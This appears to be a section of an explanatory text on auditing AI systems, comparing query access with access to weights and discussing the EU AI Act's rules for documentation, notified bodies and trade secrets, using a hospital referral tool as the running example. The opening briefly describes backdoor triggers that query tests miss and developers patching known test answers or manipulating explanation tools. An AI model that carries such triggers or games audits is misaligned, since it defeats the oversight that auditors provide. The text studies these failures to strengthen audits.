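Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues point out that query tests therefore often miss rare failures, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Queries also can't show which part of a system produced an output. If the hospital software had a filter that marked every letter containing the word "tumour" as urgent, an auditor might attribute the filter's decisions to the graph.

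A developer who knows the test questions can correct the outputs for those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Tools that explain a decision by varying the input can also be manipulated, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which such tools gave misleading explanations of harmful decisions.

The most interesting argument for giving auditors access to a model's internal values is that it can help them prove a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can query the model many times and get answers that seem unaffected, but the next one may be different. With internal access, the auditor can also train a classifier to detect from the model's internal values whether the user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the difference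 and so can't respond to it.

This would be stronger evidence than a list of good answers, but one classifier's failure doesn't show that every classifier would fail. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that researchers have thoroughly analysed networks only on simple tasks. Much of their other evidence concerns deliberate attacks and hidden harmful abilities, where knowing the weights helps a great deal because a program can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. An auditor of a system's assumptions has a narrower task and can often learn more from a changed graph than from the weights.

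### The case for behavioural testing

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least query access. Query access gives auditors concrete evidence about the system itself rather than only a document's description of it. The same tests work on any kind of model, and auditors can repeat them with little effort and try situations that have not yet occurred. The results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

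That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same version, with the same settings, that real users get. Even so, evidence about behaviour has exposed serious problems. Verma and colleagues cite an audit by the news organisation ProPublica, which found bias against defendants of colour in COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica compared the scores with later arrest records and did not need to see inside the program. The comparison could show that the errors fell unequally, but not which assumption in the program was responsible.

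Behavioural tests can also put an upper limit on how often a fault occurs. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 letters at random from the hospital's files and changes the postcode in each, and every decision stays the same. If the change affected the decision for a share *p* of all letters, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the change affects no more than about 0.3% of decisions. In a hospital that receives 200,000 letters a year, that could still be about 600 patients. The limit applies only to letters like those in the sample.

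A hospital manager who wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions may need only query access. Someone who wants to know whether the software follows the medical graph also needs to change the graph, which is still a behavioural test. Supporters of query access and supporters of full access therefore have much less to disagree about when developers keep knowledge in a replaceable file. They still disagree about facts trained into weights and information hidden in concept values, because the auditor has no separate file to change.

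### What providers must write down

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must prepare technical documentation for national authorities and notified bodies, which are independent organisations that EU countries designate to assess products. The Act does not require providers to publish this documentation.

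In the European Commission's online edition, *Annex IV* requires providers to describe, at a minimum, the system's general logic and key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". They must also explain what the system is designed to optimise, how its components fit together, where the training data came from and how it was labelled. They must include signed and dated test reports.

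For the referral software, a careful provider would describe the graph and explain why the designers chose it. But the provider must supply descriptions, and the list doesn't explicitly require the graph itself. The list also covers only the assumptions people made when they designed the system, and training can change a network's assumptions, as it did in Towell and Shavlik's DNA network. The test reports must cover accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, so a provider could probably complete the documentation without changing a triple to see what happens.

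The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones provide this information on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system, receive less. Article 13, which the 2026 regulation does not amend, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight, and describe any features that help explain the output. The hospital would therefore learn how accurate the referral software is and how staff should supervise it, but Article 13 does not entitle the hospital to read or replace the graph. As Verma and colleagues note, the Act also does not prescribe a technique for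 making a system explainable in an audit.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices and lifts, that already have their own assessment procedures. The table shows who checks each kind of system before it goes on sale and when the rules start to apply under the European Union's 2026 amendments.

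| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied official EU standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

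The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The European Union's 2026 regulation confirms that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems. Verma and colleagues write that notified bodies will also evaluate systems for hiring, education and government services, which is wrong for systems that are high-risk only because of those uses. A monotonic credit-scoring network would also need no outside assessment under the Act, even though an assessor with the weights could check its directions of effect with a few hundred multiplications.

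Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by relying on official standards. The manufacturer may do this for a product containing high-risk AI, provided that it has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Under the amended text, adding high-risk AI as a safety component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

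Many existing systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation does not specify whether rewriting a knowledge graph counts as a significant change of design. This matters a great deal for hybrid systems, because a new graph can change every decision without altering any code or weights.

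### What an assessment body may examine

If the referral software is a medical device that needs a notified body, the provider chooses which body to apply to and declares that it has not applied to another. The body first examines the documentation. The European Commission's edition of *Annex VII* then sets out three further powers, which the 2026 regulation also applies to AI in regulated products:

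1. **Data.** Where relevant and necessary for its task, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
2. **Tests.** The body can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests are not satisfactory, the body must carry out suitable tests itself.
3. **Trained models.** The body can examine the model and its parameters only if it needs to, has exhausted all other reasonable means and submits a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

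This order suits an audit of assumptions fairly well. The concept labels are part of the training data, so the body could check what "unexplained weight loss" means before it asks for any model weights. It could also require the provider to rerun the software with altered triples. But its tests have to serve the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, and following a knowledge graph is not one of them. The body would have to argue, for example, that the documentation misstates the graph's role, or that the software becomes inaccurate when its medical facts change.

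Labels from the provider may repeat the provider's mistakes. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, says its members will need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, to independent, well-documented data for additional tests. For the referral software, this could mean letters from other hospitals, labelled by other doctors.

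After the software goes on sale, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. The provider must also report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the software needs a new assessment. A hospital supplier that corrects its knowledge graph every week may have to justify many of those corrections, even though developers often mention easy correction as an advantage of knowledge graphs. The supplier can reduce this work by describing planned updates in the original documentation.

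The assessors also need the right expertise. The European Union's 2026 regulation gives notified bodies separate codes for symbolic and knowledge-based AI, for machine learning on different kinds of data, and for generative AI. No code specifically covers systems that combine a graph with a network. A body assessing the referral software would presumably need the code for symbolic AI and the one for machine learning on text. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess AI before they are designated under the Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

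### Access after a system is on sale

Outside scrutiny of systems that providers assess themselves depends mainly on public authorities. Article 74 of the Act gives national authorities access to documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks were not enough. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documentation through those authorities. Researchers, journalists and rejected job applicants have no such right.

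The EU's AI Office supervises many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the EU's 2026 regulation, it can order these companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can fine them for supplying incorrect or misleading information. It can also inspect their premises and appoint independent auditors. These powers could allow an auditor to rerun a system with a changed knowledge file. But the Office has to decide to use them, and by then the system may have made thousands of decisions.

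US rules on outside audits give auditors less access. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which Casper and colleagues cite as an example of a required risk assessment. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and can do this from past results without seeing the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers of the most advanced models to report how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but lets them remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Neither law entitles an auditor to see or replace a knowledge file. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, provides for AI auditors to enrol with the state, but enrolment alone would not give them access to any system.

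### Trade secrets and the choice of what to show

A medical knowledge graph may be more useful to a competitor than a set of weights, because anyone who can read it can copy it into another product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that overly broad access could make a company lose its competitive advantage or help attackers. Companies have made similar arguments when lobbying. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues report and call unsubstantiated.

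Casper and colleagues also describe ways of giving auditors access without letting them take anything away. In one proposal, auditors develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests to be run on the real ones. For the referral software, the auditor could write changes using a small sample graph, have them run on the real graph, and receive only the resulting decisions. Auditors who need to see everything could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules already bind financial auditors to confidentiality. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

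Interfaces of this kind need careful design because an auditor could reconstruct the weights by combining some internal values that look harmless. Similarly, someone who could test unlimited changes to a hidden graph might gradually work out what it contains. Limiting the number of tests would protect the company but also reduce what the auditor could find.

A provider that chooses what to disclose can also mislead an auditor without making a false statement. It could show the main medical graph but leave out a file of exceptions for one hospital, or provide last year's version of the graph. In 2024, Casper and colleagues found that developers mostly evaluated unreleased and proprietary systems themselves and disclosed methods and results selectively. They argue that developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it.

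The auditor has to confirm that the disclosed graph is the one the software loads. The software could record a hash of the graph file with every decision. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters a triple. If the hash of the disclosed graph matches the one in the hospital's records, the auditor has the right version, provided the records are genuine. Checking whether they are genuine would require inspecting the software or watching it run.
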